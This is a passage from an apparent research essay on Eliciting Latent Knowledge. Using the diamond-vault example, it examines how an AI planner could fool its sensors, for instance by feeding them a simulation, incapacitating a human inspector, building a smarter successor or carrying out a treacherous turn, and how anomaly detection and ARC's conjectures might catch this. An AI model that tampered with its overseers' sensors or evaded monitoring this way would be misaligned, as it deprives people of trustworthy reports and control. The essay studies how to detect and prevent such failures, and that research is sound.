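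Quinn's distinction separates two plans that both end in theft. The swap uses the diamond, because the real one has to be moved to make room for the fake, and the loss follows from that move. The screen plan doesn't use the diamond and works whether it stays or goes, so it needs no fact about the diamond. This difference affects what the owner should ask. A question about whether the real diamond is still on the pedestal is about something the swap needs, even if the planner has never worked out where the diamond ends up.

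But involvement can lead to a harm that nobody foresaw. Fischer and colleagues imagine Jack, who wants Sam out of the library while he asks Mary for a date. Jack makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse, Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam to serve his own purpose, and this led to a death he did not foresee. Fischer and colleagues use the case to argue that Quinn's definition condemns the wrong people, and that tightening it to exclude Jack brings back the problem of closeness. The case shows that a planner can work out how its plan uses something without working out what harm will follow.

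*The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) defends the doctrine against the objection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* finds that no clear resolution has emerged. An owner does not need to settle this philosophical dispute. Asking about the pedestal, the diamond and the vault separately is safer than asking a single question about "harm" and relying on the planner to draw the line in the right place.

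### Harms that the predictor works out anyway

A planner may have computed a harm even if the harm is incidental. The removal test is based on the score, but developers train the predictor to forecast every sensor reading, including those that don't affect the score. Suppose the developers have held out a pressure plate under the pedestal, and a theft behind the screen changes the plate's reading. A predictor that forecasts this reading correctly for plan after plan must respond to the theft, even though the search would have chosen the same plan without the theft.

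The timing of the readings also matters. If the screen might rip before the end of the forecast, the later footage depends on whether the diamond is still behind it. Readings from before the screen goes up can matter too. A commenter on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* noted that even if the thief makes the later readings identical to innocent ones, something in the earlier readings has led the predictor to predict tampering. The predictor has learned to detect signs that people have not learned to look for. If it recognizes a thief by how he approaches the pedestal, it may already have computed what he is about to do.

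Some predictors would compute the theft even if it affected no reading. The Bayes net that Christiano and colleagues use as a test case would do so if the diamond's position were one of its variables, because they stipulate that it works out every variable before it outputs a video. But they note that the full calculation could be very hard and that a realistic predictor would probably approximate it. A predictor that has to output only the video can skip any variable that doesn't affect the video and still give the same forecast.

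So the rejoinder holds if the harm changes a reading the predictor must get right, or if the predictor computes the whole scene before deriving any readings from it. It can fail if neither is true, for instance if a predictor has learned to stop tracking the diamond's position once the screen is up. Wentworth thought a predictor might never calculate whether the thief took the diamond, since the readings would be the same either way. He still thought the problem was solvable in principle, because the planned actions contain information about what happens to the diamond. But someone would have to extract the predictor's model of the world and use it to calculate the answer, which takes more work than reading out an answer the predictor has already computed.

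If the reporter can report only some harms, rejecting the plans with reported harms makes unreported harms more common among the plans that remain. Suppose 110 plans tie for the top score. Ten protect the diamond, 90 do harm that the reporter reports, and ten do harm that no part of the planner has computed. A plan chosen at random has a 1 in 11 chance of doing unreported harm, but after the owner rejects the 90, the chance is 1 in 2. A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar point about developers who keep trying new systems until one passes the check on held-out data. Each failure is evidence that fooling sensors is a common strategy, so a system that passes after many failures is more likely to have fooled the held-out sensors too than one that passes at the first attempt. If those sensors are different in kind and hard to fool, passing should still be evidence of honesty for several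 rounds, though weaker evidence each time. Another participant wanted developers to rethink their approach whenever the check failed, because otherwise they might iterate until they found a plan that evaded the check in a way that was hard to notice.

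## Predictors that stop tracking the diamond once the sensors are fooled

A predictor that no longer tracks the real diamond can still contain something that looks like an answer to the owner's question, and an honest reporter may report it. Adam Shimi described such a predictor in February 2022, in a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, Rob Miles and Wentworth.

His example is a family of plans he calls going into the matrix. Each plan tampers with every sensor, in a way the sensors cannot reveal, and feeds them the readings they would have given if the system had done nothing. After that, the plan may do anything as long as it never undoes the tampering. Christiano and colleagues also count a person who visits the vault and writes a report on what they find as a sensor. In their worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

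Once the sensors are fooled, the real diamond no longer affects the readings. They come from a simulated vault containing a simulated diamond, which behaves just as the real one would have if the system had done nothing. The predictor already has a model of how the diamond behaves in that case, so it can save computation by using that model for the simulated diamond and no longer tracking the real one.

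### One variable for two diamonds

Suppose that nobody would have come near the vault that night, so the simulated diamond simply stays on its pedestal. An economical predictor can then manage with two variables:

```
source  = "room"        # where the video comes from
diamond = "pedestal"    # where the diamond is

for each action in the plan:
    if source is "room":
        if the action feeds the sensors a simulation for good:
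            source  = "simulation"
            diamond = "pedestal"    # from here on, the simulated diamond
        else:
            diamond = wherever the action leaves the diamond
    add to the forecast a picture with the diamond at this position
```

Once `source` is "simulation", the program skips the line that works out what an action does to the diamond. Two plans might both begin by starting the simulation. In the first, a robot arm then carries the diamond out of the back door. In the second, nothing else happens.

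| Stage | Real diamond, first plan | Real diamond, second plan | `source`, both plans | `diamond`, both plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Pedestal | Pedestal | Room | Pedestal |
| The simulation begins | Pedestal | Pedestal | Simulation | Pedestal |
| The arm moves, or nothing happens | Outside | Pedestal | Simulation | Pedestal |

Both forecasts show a diamond on its pedestal, and both are correct. The two variables also end up with the same values under both plans, so a perfect translator that looks up `diamond` returns "in the vault" both times, which is false for the first plan.

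The plan contains everything needed to find the diamond, since running the skipped line shows that the arm takes it outside. A predictor with a third variable could run that line and track the simulated diamond separately. But it would do more work for the same forecasts, so training on sensor readings gives it no advantage. The theft also fails the removal test, so the score doesn't depend on it either. Shimi thought predictors that skip the line were possible, somewhat more efficient and just as accurate, though he did not claim they were likely. The possibility alone is a problem for anyone who wants a method that works in the worst case.

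The false answer does not violate the ELK standard, because nothing in the predictor marks "outside" as the better answer. Still, a translator could do better with almost no extra work. Christiano and colleagues picture a translator that works out each human concept from one or more of the predictor's variables. A translator that read `source` along with `diamond` could answer that the predictor has no record of the real diamond. It would give that answer for both plans, but the owner would at least have a warning. Shimi's example therefore depends on a translator that takes `diamond` to mean the same thing before and after the switch.

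### Asking about the sensors instead

Shimi's own repair relies on the same variable. The shortcut gives correct forecasts only if the predictor has registered that it will not leave the simulation. If the simulation were going to fail an hour later, the camera would then show an empty pedestal, and a predictor that had dropped the diamond would wrongly forecast a full one. (Strictly, the tampering only has to outlast the forecast, so a predictor that forecasts ten minutes of footage can use the shortcut more often than one that forecasts a year.)

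The owner can therefore ask whether anything has tampered with the sensors. The reporter reads `source` and returns "yes" for both plans, so the owner rejects both. One of them leaves the diamond alone, but it also blinds every sensor in the building, so an owner has little use for it.

Shimi was uneasy about how the repair worked. The owner had asked a clear question about a simple physical object, and the translator was perfect, yet the owner still had to ask about something else to judge the plan. Shimi wondered how many other plans would need a further question, and then constructed such a plan.

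### A successor whose moves nobody can forecast

In Shimi's second family of plans, the system builds another AI that is strictly smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot forecast what this successor will do, but it can forecast that the sensors will show what they would have shown if the system had done nothing. He compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, whose opponents can rarely foresee his moves but can be confident of losing.

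The successor might guard the diamond, or it might sell it and feed the sensors a simulation. A predictor that saves computation doesn't compute which. It stops tracking the vault when the successor starts up and leaves `source` at "room" and `diamond` at "pedestal", because those values produce the right video. A reporter that looks up the two variables answers that the diamond is in the vault and that nothing has tampered with the sensors. Shimi was less sure about the second answer than about anything in his first example, but he found it plausible because the predictor is reusing its model of the ordinary vault and may have no variable for whether the sensors are showing a simulation.

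As before, the predictor can take the shortcut only because it represents something about the plan, in this case what the successor can do. So a third question is whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. Shimi left the next step to the reader. Suppose the plan hires a contractor, and the predictor has learned only that this contractor's clients always end up with good footage. The predictor then has no variable for whether the contractor posts guards or builds an AI of its own.

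| Plan | Is the diamond in the vault? | Has anything tampered with the sensors? | Does the plan build an AI that could tamper with them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a simulation, then remove the diamond | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build the successor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hire the contractor | Yes | No | No |

Some question would expose the problem with each plan, such as a question about contractors for the third. Shimi worried that an owner would need to know all such questions in advance to be sure about the diamond. Two worked examples and an invented third don't show that there are many such questions, but they also give no reason to think the list ends.

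The list might be replaced with one broader question, whether the video shows a diamond because the diamond is there and the camera is working as usual. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to distinguish this causal story from all others. They don't need details about the others, and if something stranger happened, they would accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer. The simulation plan clearly departs from the ordinary story. With the successor and the contractor, the predictor has not worked out whether the ordinary story is true or false, so a reporter that affirms it does not contradict anything the predictor knows. An owner could approve a plan only if the predictor has worked out that the story is true by following the diamond and the camera all the way through. All three plans would fail this test, and the owner would not need to think of successors or contractors beforehand.

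That rule also rejects every good plan whose result the predictor forecasts by a rule of thumb, including building a successor that really would guard the diamond. The most effective plans may be mostly of this kind.

A predictor that assigned probabilities to the successor's possible behaviour would be more useful. If it put 60% on guarding the diamond and 40% on faking the readings, an honest reporter could report the 40%, and the owner would reject the plan without knowing how the successor would fake them. Christiano and colleagues, discussing how to defend people against a clever manipulator, suggest that an AI may usually be able to reason about its adversary only in the abstract, without working through any particular move. They hope such reasoning would also support answers about what else might have happened, but call this "far from certain".

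### What the search might know

A commenter on Shimi's write-up asked how either story leads to disaster, since a reporter could well be wrong about things the AI had never worked out, but the AI couldn't use those things either. For example, it couldn't base a *treacherous turn* on them, in which it behaves well until it can act against its developers and then does so. The commenter also asked how the successor came to exist, and why the AI had not applied its developers' safety techniques when building it.

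The first part of this objection holds for deliberate harm, though the owner can still lose the diamond by accident. Suppose 1,000 plans that start the simulation tie for the top score, and ten of them also remove the diamond. If nothing in the system has computed the theft, a random choice among the tied plans removes the diamond 1% of the time. If the search could distinguish those ten plans from the rest and always selected one of them, it could remove the diamond every time without lowering its score.

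Shimi replied that he had been thinking of the search and the predictor as separate, as they are in the vault. The search could then prepare a treacherous turn while the predictor had no information about it, even though the predictor could have computed it if its forecasts had required that.

The commenter agreed that a separate search was dangerous, and called the arrangement obviously doomed if one plans for the worst case. The search has information about how and why it chose its actions, and the predictor doesn't. The commenter compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit and hard to detect from the finished text. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar gap between two people of equal ability. In their example, the vault's camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person might think of. An operator who wants to fool the camera thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and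 exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine.

The commenter therefore imagined a different design, with most of the computation in layers that the whole system shares and three small parts on top. One part predicts sensor readings and learns from recorded data, another chooses actions and learns from human feedback, and the third is the reporter. The commenter hoped that nearly all the relevant knowledge would be in the shared layers, where the reporter could use it. To be surer, developers could also give the reporter the weights, internal activations and outputs of the part that chooses actions.

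Another participant found this puzzling because, in the vault example, the shared layers that model the situation take the planned actions as input. A search built on top of them would therefore receive the consequences of a plan it had not yet chosen. The participant suggested choosing one action at a time. The shared layers would take in the list of actions so far, which starts empty, and the search would add the next one.

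The participant also asked why a search would be under any pressure to deceive if it simply picked a plan that the reporter approved. The commenter thought the same problem would arise, because whatever generated the candidate plans could know things about them that the predictor did not. In the commenter's version, the reporter instead helps people understand and rate a proposed action, and the ratings then train the search. An answer to the question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* similarly says that the Alignment Research Center hopes to train systems on how much people like the actions they propose, and to use ELK where the system understands something that people do not. It adds that the same difficulty arises for a system that searches for actions that a trained evaluator rates highly, which is how the vault works.

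Shimi came to see his examples as a hardness result for ELK without access to the search, and agreed that they would not really apply with access. He added that the original ELK report does not state that access is required, and that whether an alignment team can get it depends on the architecture and on how early the team gets involved. The report comes close in a footnote, where Christiano and colleagues write that if the search used its own learned models, they would in practice care about ELK for each model.

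Shimi conceded more than he had to, because access to the search helps only if the search contains the missing fact. A brute-force search that tries every action sequence and compares the scores does not compute where the diamond goes, so a reporter with complete access to it would find no computation of the theft. The simulation example therefore still works against the original vault, and the repair still works too, since it depends only on a variable in the predictor. The example does not work against a predictor that calculates the whole scene, including the parts that don't affect a reading. Such a predictor could still fail on the successor, whose behaviour is too hard for it to calculate.

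Sharing layers makes a difference when the search is itself a learned model that has computed what will happen to the diamond. The system then contains that fact, and the reporter needs access to the part that holds it. Training might leave the fact in the small part that chooses actions, outside the shared layers, so it is worth letting the reporter read that part too, as the commenter suggests. Access to the search could also help with the successor. A learned search that designed the successor to get hold of the diamond may be as unable as the predictor to forecast the successor's moves, but it has computed what the successor is for. An honest answer about that purpose would be enough for the owner to reject the plan.

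## Success through a fact the predictor uses but cannot tell apart

Shimi's predictors misled their reporters by skipping a calculation. A predictor might also carry out every step its forecast needs, and forecast correctly, without any step that distinguishes a faked result from a real one. Christiano uses arithmetic to model this in his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center on distinguishing mechanisms. A *mechanism* is one of several distinct ways the same predicted result can come about.

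### A test that 561 passes

A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Nobody can check this for a number with hundreds of digits by trying divisors one at a time, so people use indirect tests. To apply the Fermat test to a number n, pick a random number a smaller than n, raise it to the power n, and divide by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. In symbols, the condition is

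a^n = a (mod n),

where "mod n" means that both sides leave the same remainder on division by n. The test is fast even for huge numbers, because a computer can reach a^n by repeated squaring.

Every prime passes for every a. Almost all other numbers fail for some a, and one that passes the first time usually fails when a second random a is tried. But a few numbers that aren't prime, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. There are seven of them below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes. So a randomly chosen number below 10,000 that passes for every a has about a 99.4% chance of being prime.

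Now suppose a search has to find a prime from 558 to 562, and the Fermat test is its only way of recognizing one. There are no primes in this range. With a = 2, the search gets these results:

| n | Prime factors | Remainder of 2^n on division by n | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 558 | 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 | 442 | No |
| 559 | 13 × 43 | 323 | No |
| 560 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 7 | 256 | No |
| 561 | 3 × 11 × 17 | 2 | Yes |
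| 562 | 2 × 281 | 4 | No |

The search returns 561, and trying more values of a would not change that.

To see why 561 passes, subtract 1 from each of its prime factors, which gives 2, 10 and 16. All three divide 560. By a theorem of Fermat's, if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Since a^560 is a power of a^2, of a^10 and of a^16, it leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, by 11 and by 17. Multiplying by a once more shows that a^561 and a leave the same remainder on division by each of these primes, and therefore by their product, 561. (If one of the primes divides a, both remainders for that prime are 0.)

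A prime passes for a simpler reason. Its only prime factor is itself, so p−1 and n−1 are the same number. Christiano describes the Carmichael case as a set of favourable coincidences, but one condition covers both: for every prime p that divides n, p−1 divides n−1. (His post omits a second requirement, that no prime divides n twice. Without it, 9 would count as passing, although 2^9 leaves remainder 8.)

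The search never found the factors 3, 11 and 17 and never checked what divides 560. Yet it picked 561 because those divisions leave no remainder, which is true of no other number in the range. The result depended on the factors, although nothing in the computation represented them.

The restricted range also made the test useless as evidence, because a number that passes normally has a 99.4% chance of being prime but here had no chance. Christiano expects this whenever a search looks for a number that passes and has a further property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers.

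### What the working contains

The Miller–Rabin test can tell 561 from a prime. It uses the fact that if n is prime, only two remainders, 1 and n−1, give 1 when squared. (If x² leaves remainder 1, then n divides (x−1)(x+1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors.) So start with a^(n−1), which leaves remainder 1, and keep halving the exponent. For a prime, the first remainder that isn't 1 has to be n−1. For 561 with a = 2,

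2^560 = 1, 2^280 = 1, 2^140 = 67 (mod 561).

561 is not prime, since 67 is neither 1 nor 560. We can also use 67 to find factors of 561. The product 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and the largest common factor of 66 and 561 is 33, while that of 68 and 561 is 17. An unlucky choice of a can let a composite number pass this test too, but only primes pass for most values of a.

Did the search have this evidence when it chose 561? That depends on how it calculated the power. One standard method builds up the exponent one binary digit at a time:

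| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 561 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 561 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 359 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 2 |

The working includes the 67 followed by a 1, which shows that 561 is composite. For any odd n, this method computes all the powers below n−1 that the Miller–Rabin test examines. A reporter that could read the intermediate remainders, and had learned what to look for, could reject 561 with almost no extra computation.

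Another standard method squares 2 repeatedly to get its powers with exponents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, then multiplies together those whose exponents add up to 561. It gives the same output for every number but never calculates the 140th or 280th power. A reporter would have to calculate them itself, which takes about as much work as the original test.

So two predictors that always make the same forecast can differ in whether they contain anything for a reporter to read. Neither has an entry for "not prime", but one leaves a trace from which a reader who knows some number theory can infer it.

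### From numbers to sensors

Each part of the arithmetic has a counterpart in the vault:

| Search for a prime | Search for a plan |
|---|---|
| The Fermat test | The predictor, together with the model that judges its videos |
| The number passes | The predicted video looks good |
| The number is prime | The diamond is safe and the camera shows it |
| The number is a Carmichael number | The plan tampers with the camera |
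| Only numbers from 558 to 562 are allowed | Only plans that the vault's actuators can carry out are allowed |
| The search returns 561 | The search returns the screen plan |

In Christiano's version, the sensors show smiling human faces. People explain the faces by supposing happy humans are in front of the camera, much as someone who saw many numbers pass the test might come up with the idea of a prime. An AI then selects actions that lead to predictions of smiling faces, and ends up tampering.

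The doubtful step is in the first row. A predictor that models the room as a collection of solid objects would include a screen under one plan but not the other. For the analogy to hold, the predictor must reach both forecasts by a calculation in which a screen and an intact room differ as little as 561 and a prime do in the Fermat test. Christiano concedes that such an AI would have an extremely tenuous understanding of what a human face is. He suggests that primality may be a special case because it has so little internal structure. A diamond has weight, casts a shadow and takes time to move, and a predictor that gets all of these right has many chances to treat a real diamond and a film of one differently. He pursues the analogy anyway because the Alignment Research Center wants methods that work in the worst case, so even an exotic counterexample is useful.

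### Whether this is only a lack of capability

The commenter who invented etheric interference made the same objection to the Fermat example, that the AI merely lacks a capability. It will fail on Carmichael numbers if its training data happens to contain none.

Christiano answered that the AI can predict that a Carmichael number will look prime by running the test. It can go through random candidates until one passes, just as a planner can go through actions until it predicts that one will look great. The AI selects 561 on purpose, in the sense that it discarded the other four numbers and kept the one that passed, without ever selecting etheric interference on purpose.

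More data of the usual kind wouldn't help either, because the predictor correctly forecast that 561 would pass. Training on sensor readings corrects wrong forecasts, but a successful tampering plan produces exactly the footage the predictor forecast. Developers would need cases they had labelled as tampering and a model that could learn from them to recognize it.

The commenter is still right that the planner lacks a capability, since it can't recognize a number like 561 for what it is. The planner is dangerous because it lacks this capability but is good at finding such numbers.

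Some people might prefer not to call this an alignment failure, since the AI didn't know what it was doing. Christiano would accept that excuse if "knowledge" had a clear definition, much as he would excuse an AI that started a nuclear war the way an equally competent human would. But while the word remains so vague, he thinks the excuse makes "sweeping all failures into the gaps that we don't understand" too easy. People would still have built an AI that took creative and competent actions to disempower them. He would rather find out whether this can happen and, ideally, rule it out.

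The owner can be asking for something definite even if neither the owner nor the AI can tell the two cases apart. For example, "no divisors except 1 and itself" was an exact definition of a prime long before anyone had a fast and reliable way to apply it to large numbers. The owner can likewise care whether the diamond is in the vault even if no quick check would settle it.

### Asking whether a result came about for its normal reason

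*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, the approach Kumar had in mind, tries to catch the vault's version of 561 without first defining tampering. It checks whether the usual explanation of a safe-looking forecast also applies to a new plan. The Alignment Research Center would look for that explanation in the predictor's weights, using trusted cases, in which developers are confident that the diamond on camera is really there.

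Let f(x) measure how strongly the predictor expects the diamond to look safe in case x, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new case x*, the method estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that make f vary among the trusted cases. It looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual.

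Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Normally, the picture stays the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. This time it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light the same way. The normal explanation fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond usually stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap was an enormous disturbance that the robber designed to leave the arrangement unchanged.

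A real predictor would have many reasons for forecasting a safe diamond, and some of the supposedly trusted cases might include tampering. The center's proposal for a simple version of the problem assumes that the reasons don't overlap and that bad ones account for at most a small share ε of the cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The method trusts a new forecast only if every such set accounts for it. Suppose ε is 1% and the reasons are as follows:

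| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 80% |
| The lock holds | 15% |
| An alarm scares the robber away | 4.5% |
| A screen hides the theft | 0.5% |

Without the screen, the other reasons still cover 99.5% of the cases, which is enough, so the method flags any new case that depends on the screen. Without the alarm, the other reasons cover only 95.5%, so the alarm must be among the good reasons and the method accepts it. But if nine different alarms each covered 0.5% of the cases, making up the remaining 4.5%, the method would flag them all, because any one of them could be left out.

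The center considered false alarms like these manageable. It was more worried about plans that protect the diamond in a new way. If none of the trusted cases include an attempted robbery, a clever defence against a robber is as new as a screen, and the method might flag both.

One possible remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate. Any real defence, however new, keeps the diamond in place, so the diamond causes both the picture and the reading on the plate. Tampering affects both sensors without acting through the diamond. Developers could therefore look for an explanation of why the sensors agree and check whether it involves the same common cause as in the trusted cases. The center set this idea aside because whether it works depends on details of the explanations that nobody had yet worked out.

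Researchers can test simpler versions on existing models. A language model might write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model lacks the answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A good detector should distinguish these two cases. Johnston and colleagues concluded from their mixed results that such methods may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

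### The conjecture that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable

A detector can succeed only if there is something to detect, and the center's preferred plan in 2022 relied on a conjecture that there always is. Under this conjecture, whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same result, some efficient procedure, called a *discriminator*, can determine which of them produced it in a given case. The Miller–Rabin test is a discriminator for primes and Carmichael numbers.

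Christiano knew of no counterexample, meaning a function f for which f(x) = 1 can come about in two clearly distinct ways, with no known efficient way to tell which applies to a particular x. The Fermat primality test came closest, but better tests can distinguish the primes that pass it from the composites that do.

He also mentions determinants, which can show that a matching exists without producing one. Suppose two workers each need a different job, and a grid has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a random nonzero number where the worker can do the job and a zero where they can't. The determinant is the top left number times the bottom right, minus the top right times the bottom left. If the workers can't each get a different job, both products contain a zero, so the determinant is 0. But it can also be 0 because the products cancel, as in 2 × 3 − 1 × 6, even though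 both workers can do both jobs. Here too there is a discriminator, which is to replace the nonzero entries with fresh random numbers. A cancellation will almost certainly disappear, but a zero caused by the lack of a matching will remain.

The conjecture has some intuitive support, since it would be odd for hidden structure to affect what a computation does without being detectable. Christiano was nevertheless sceptical, because a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and claims that sweeping are usually false. The lack of counterexamples was weak evidence, partly because nobody had said exactly what makes two mechanisms distinct. For example, someone could use the single condition that covers both primes and Carmichael numbers to argue that they pass by the same mechanism. He guessed there was about a 20% chance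 that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If no discriminator exists for some kind of tampering, anomaly detection fails, and so do most other approaches. Developers might find a training method that would reward an honest reporter, but training could not produce one, because no efficient reporter could recognize the tampering. Studying the predictor's internals would have the same limit. Developers could instead try to make fooling the sensors harder than protecting the diamond. Christiano thought this might keep working for a long time, but he found it frightening to depend on a balance of physical power against capable systems that would tamper if they could.

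### Finding a discriminator that exists

The conjecture might not help the owner even if it is true. In *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Benton separates two easily confused claims. The first is that, for a given model, there is an efficient program that takes an input and outputs which mechanism the model used on it. The second is that there is an efficient method that finds such a program when given the model. The owner needs the method, because a program nobody can find can't help them decide whether to approve a plan.

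For primes, we have a program that discriminates, the Miller–Rabin test, but no general procedure that would produce it from the Fermat test. Mathematicians had to invent it, and for many years they had only the weaker Fermat test. Benton suspected that even the claim that a discriminator always exists is false. He thought one must exist for sensor tampering if there is to be any chance of aligning an AI that might tamper, since otherwise no algorithm could distinguish good outcomes from faked ones.

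Christiano replied that no method is likely to work on every model, because someone could scramble a model. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 if either A or B is true could be rewritten so that nobody can follow it. A discriminator exists, since anyone with the key can unscramble the circuit and check which of A or B was true, but finding the discriminator from the scrambled version alone might be hopeless. He did not think this ruled out the approach, because training that can find the scrambled circuit should also be able to find the key, which is no harder to find. So he proposed a weaker claim, in which the method also receives a hint that is no harder to learn than the model.

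For the Fermat test, the hint might say which part of the calculation to change. Another improved test replaces the number a with the expression a + X, where X is a symbol rather than a number. If n is prime,

(a + X)^n = a + X^n (mod n),

because n divides the coefficient of every term in between. With a = 1 and n = 561, the coefficient of X³ leaves remainder 187 instead of 0, so the equation fails. (Writing out all the terms would take far too long for a large n, so the test treats X^r as 1 for some small r, which keeps the expression short.)

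The change from a to a + X looks small, and Christiano thought it might be possible to specify it with less information than the Fermat test itself, but he saw no obvious way to do so. To make the change, an automatic method would have to discover, without using any facts about numbers, how to separate primes from Carmichael numbers. That seemed hard, since nobody knew how to separate them efficiently until the 1970s. Christiano focused on this example because it looked the most hopeless, and said that solving it would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

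### From distinguishing mechanisms to explaining behaviour

The Alignment Research Center has since put most of its effort into finding explanations. Its *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman wrote in February 2025, sets out a conjecture the center formulated in 2023. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

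Neyman's version is about reversible circuits, which take in 3n bits and output 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is less than 1 in 10^444. Yet some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

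The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier V, which takes a circuit C and a hint π, such that:

- for every C with the property, some reasonably short π makes V accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

The hint points to whatever structure could explain the coincidence. It doesn't have to be a proof, and V may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which Neyman and his colleagues believe is false. With 99%, V only has to detect that a circuit is atypical in a way that might produce the coincidence.

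The discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* reports some early evidence for the conjecture. The researchers had proved a similar principle for graphs with far too many triangles, although they found the reason uninteresting. In small reversible circuits with the property, they could see at once why it held. The discussion also acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) restates it for neural networks, which are closer to the systems that matter in practice, but takes no position on whether it is true.

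None of this would establish that different mechanisms can always be told apart. The no-coincidence conjecture is about why a circuit behaves as it does over all its inputs. If true, it would guarantee a hint that explains the pattern, but not an efficient way to decide which of two mechanisms produced the output on a single input.

Later in 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* described a new, more concrete aim, which was to predict a neural network's outputs better than one could by sampling, that is, by running the network on random inputs. The *matching sampling principle* is the belief that, for any type of network, some method that analyses the network's workings can do at least as well as sampling, averaged over networks with random weights. By June 2026, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the center had an algorithm that often beat sampling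 on simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack, and the center did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify and use that structure.

Christiano's scrambled circuit remains a concern. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them after training would be hopeless. The center therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears.

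Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan. The June 2026 overview reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Its author could not explain even roughly how the method would work and doubted that anyone else at the center could, although many colleagues remained optimistic. The conjecture to which Christiano gave a 20% chance still has no exact statement, so these doubts don't refute it.

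### What an explanation can do that a discriminator cannot

Explanations and discriminators have different uses, and having one does not guarantee having the other. The condition on prime factors fully explains which numbers pass the Fermat test for every a. Combined with what mathematicians know about how common primes are, it lets them predict, without running the test, that about 1 in 14 numbers near a million will pass. But applying the condition to a particular number requires its factors, and finding the factors of a large number can be far harder than running the Miller–Rabin test. The Miller–Rabin test shows in a few steps that 561 is composite, but it doesn't explain why most numbers that pass the Fermat test are prime or predict how many exceptions there will be in a new range.

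The owner of the vault could use a discriminator to reject the screen plan. An explanation would be more useful earlier, when developers are deciding whether to trust the planner. They could use it to estimate how often the planner would cause a catastrophe under untested conditions, even if they had never seen it cause one, and then train the planner to lower that estimate. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Someone who understood why its answers were accurate could predict that they would become inaccurate once the model was in use.

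But such an estimate needs a definition of what to count. The June 2026 plan calls for a mathematically exact function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, even if it is too slow to use in practice. Such a function exists for testing whether a number is prime, since trial division always gives the right answer eventually. The owner of the vault has only a function that scores videos. An explanation of why the videos look good would predict how often they do, but it would count real protection and tampering together unless developers could also pick out the part of the explanation that depends on the diamond.

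Christiano still believes that explanations will let developers define what to train for by the causes of what they observe, so that footage would count as good only if it looked good because the diamond was there. The center had spent little time on this step recently because he expected finding explanations at all to be the main obstacle. David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) identifies a difficulty with this step too. A method with limited capacity has to choose which parts of a model's behaviour to explain. Hidden scheming contributes nothing to the model's measured performance, and Matolcsi, who used to work at the center, could not see how to make sure the method would always explain it without also spending capacity on countless other things that don't matter. A researcher who had returned to the center replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers to most of his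 questions, though the answers were not necessarily more reassuring.

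## What the search itself must contain to find a rare harmful plan

Even if the predictor cannot distinguish the screen plan from real protection, a search had to find that plan among all the candidates. Christiano suggested in 2022 that the search might contain the missing knowledge. If developers made the sensors so robust that no plan could fool them by accident, a search that found a plan to fool them would have to be "trying" to do so. Such a search presumably contains something that distinguishes tampering from protecting the diamond, so a reporter could read the search instead of the predictor.

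How well this works depends on where the search gets its candidate plans. It might draw them at random, improve one plan step by step, or have a trained network propose them.

### Drawing plans at random

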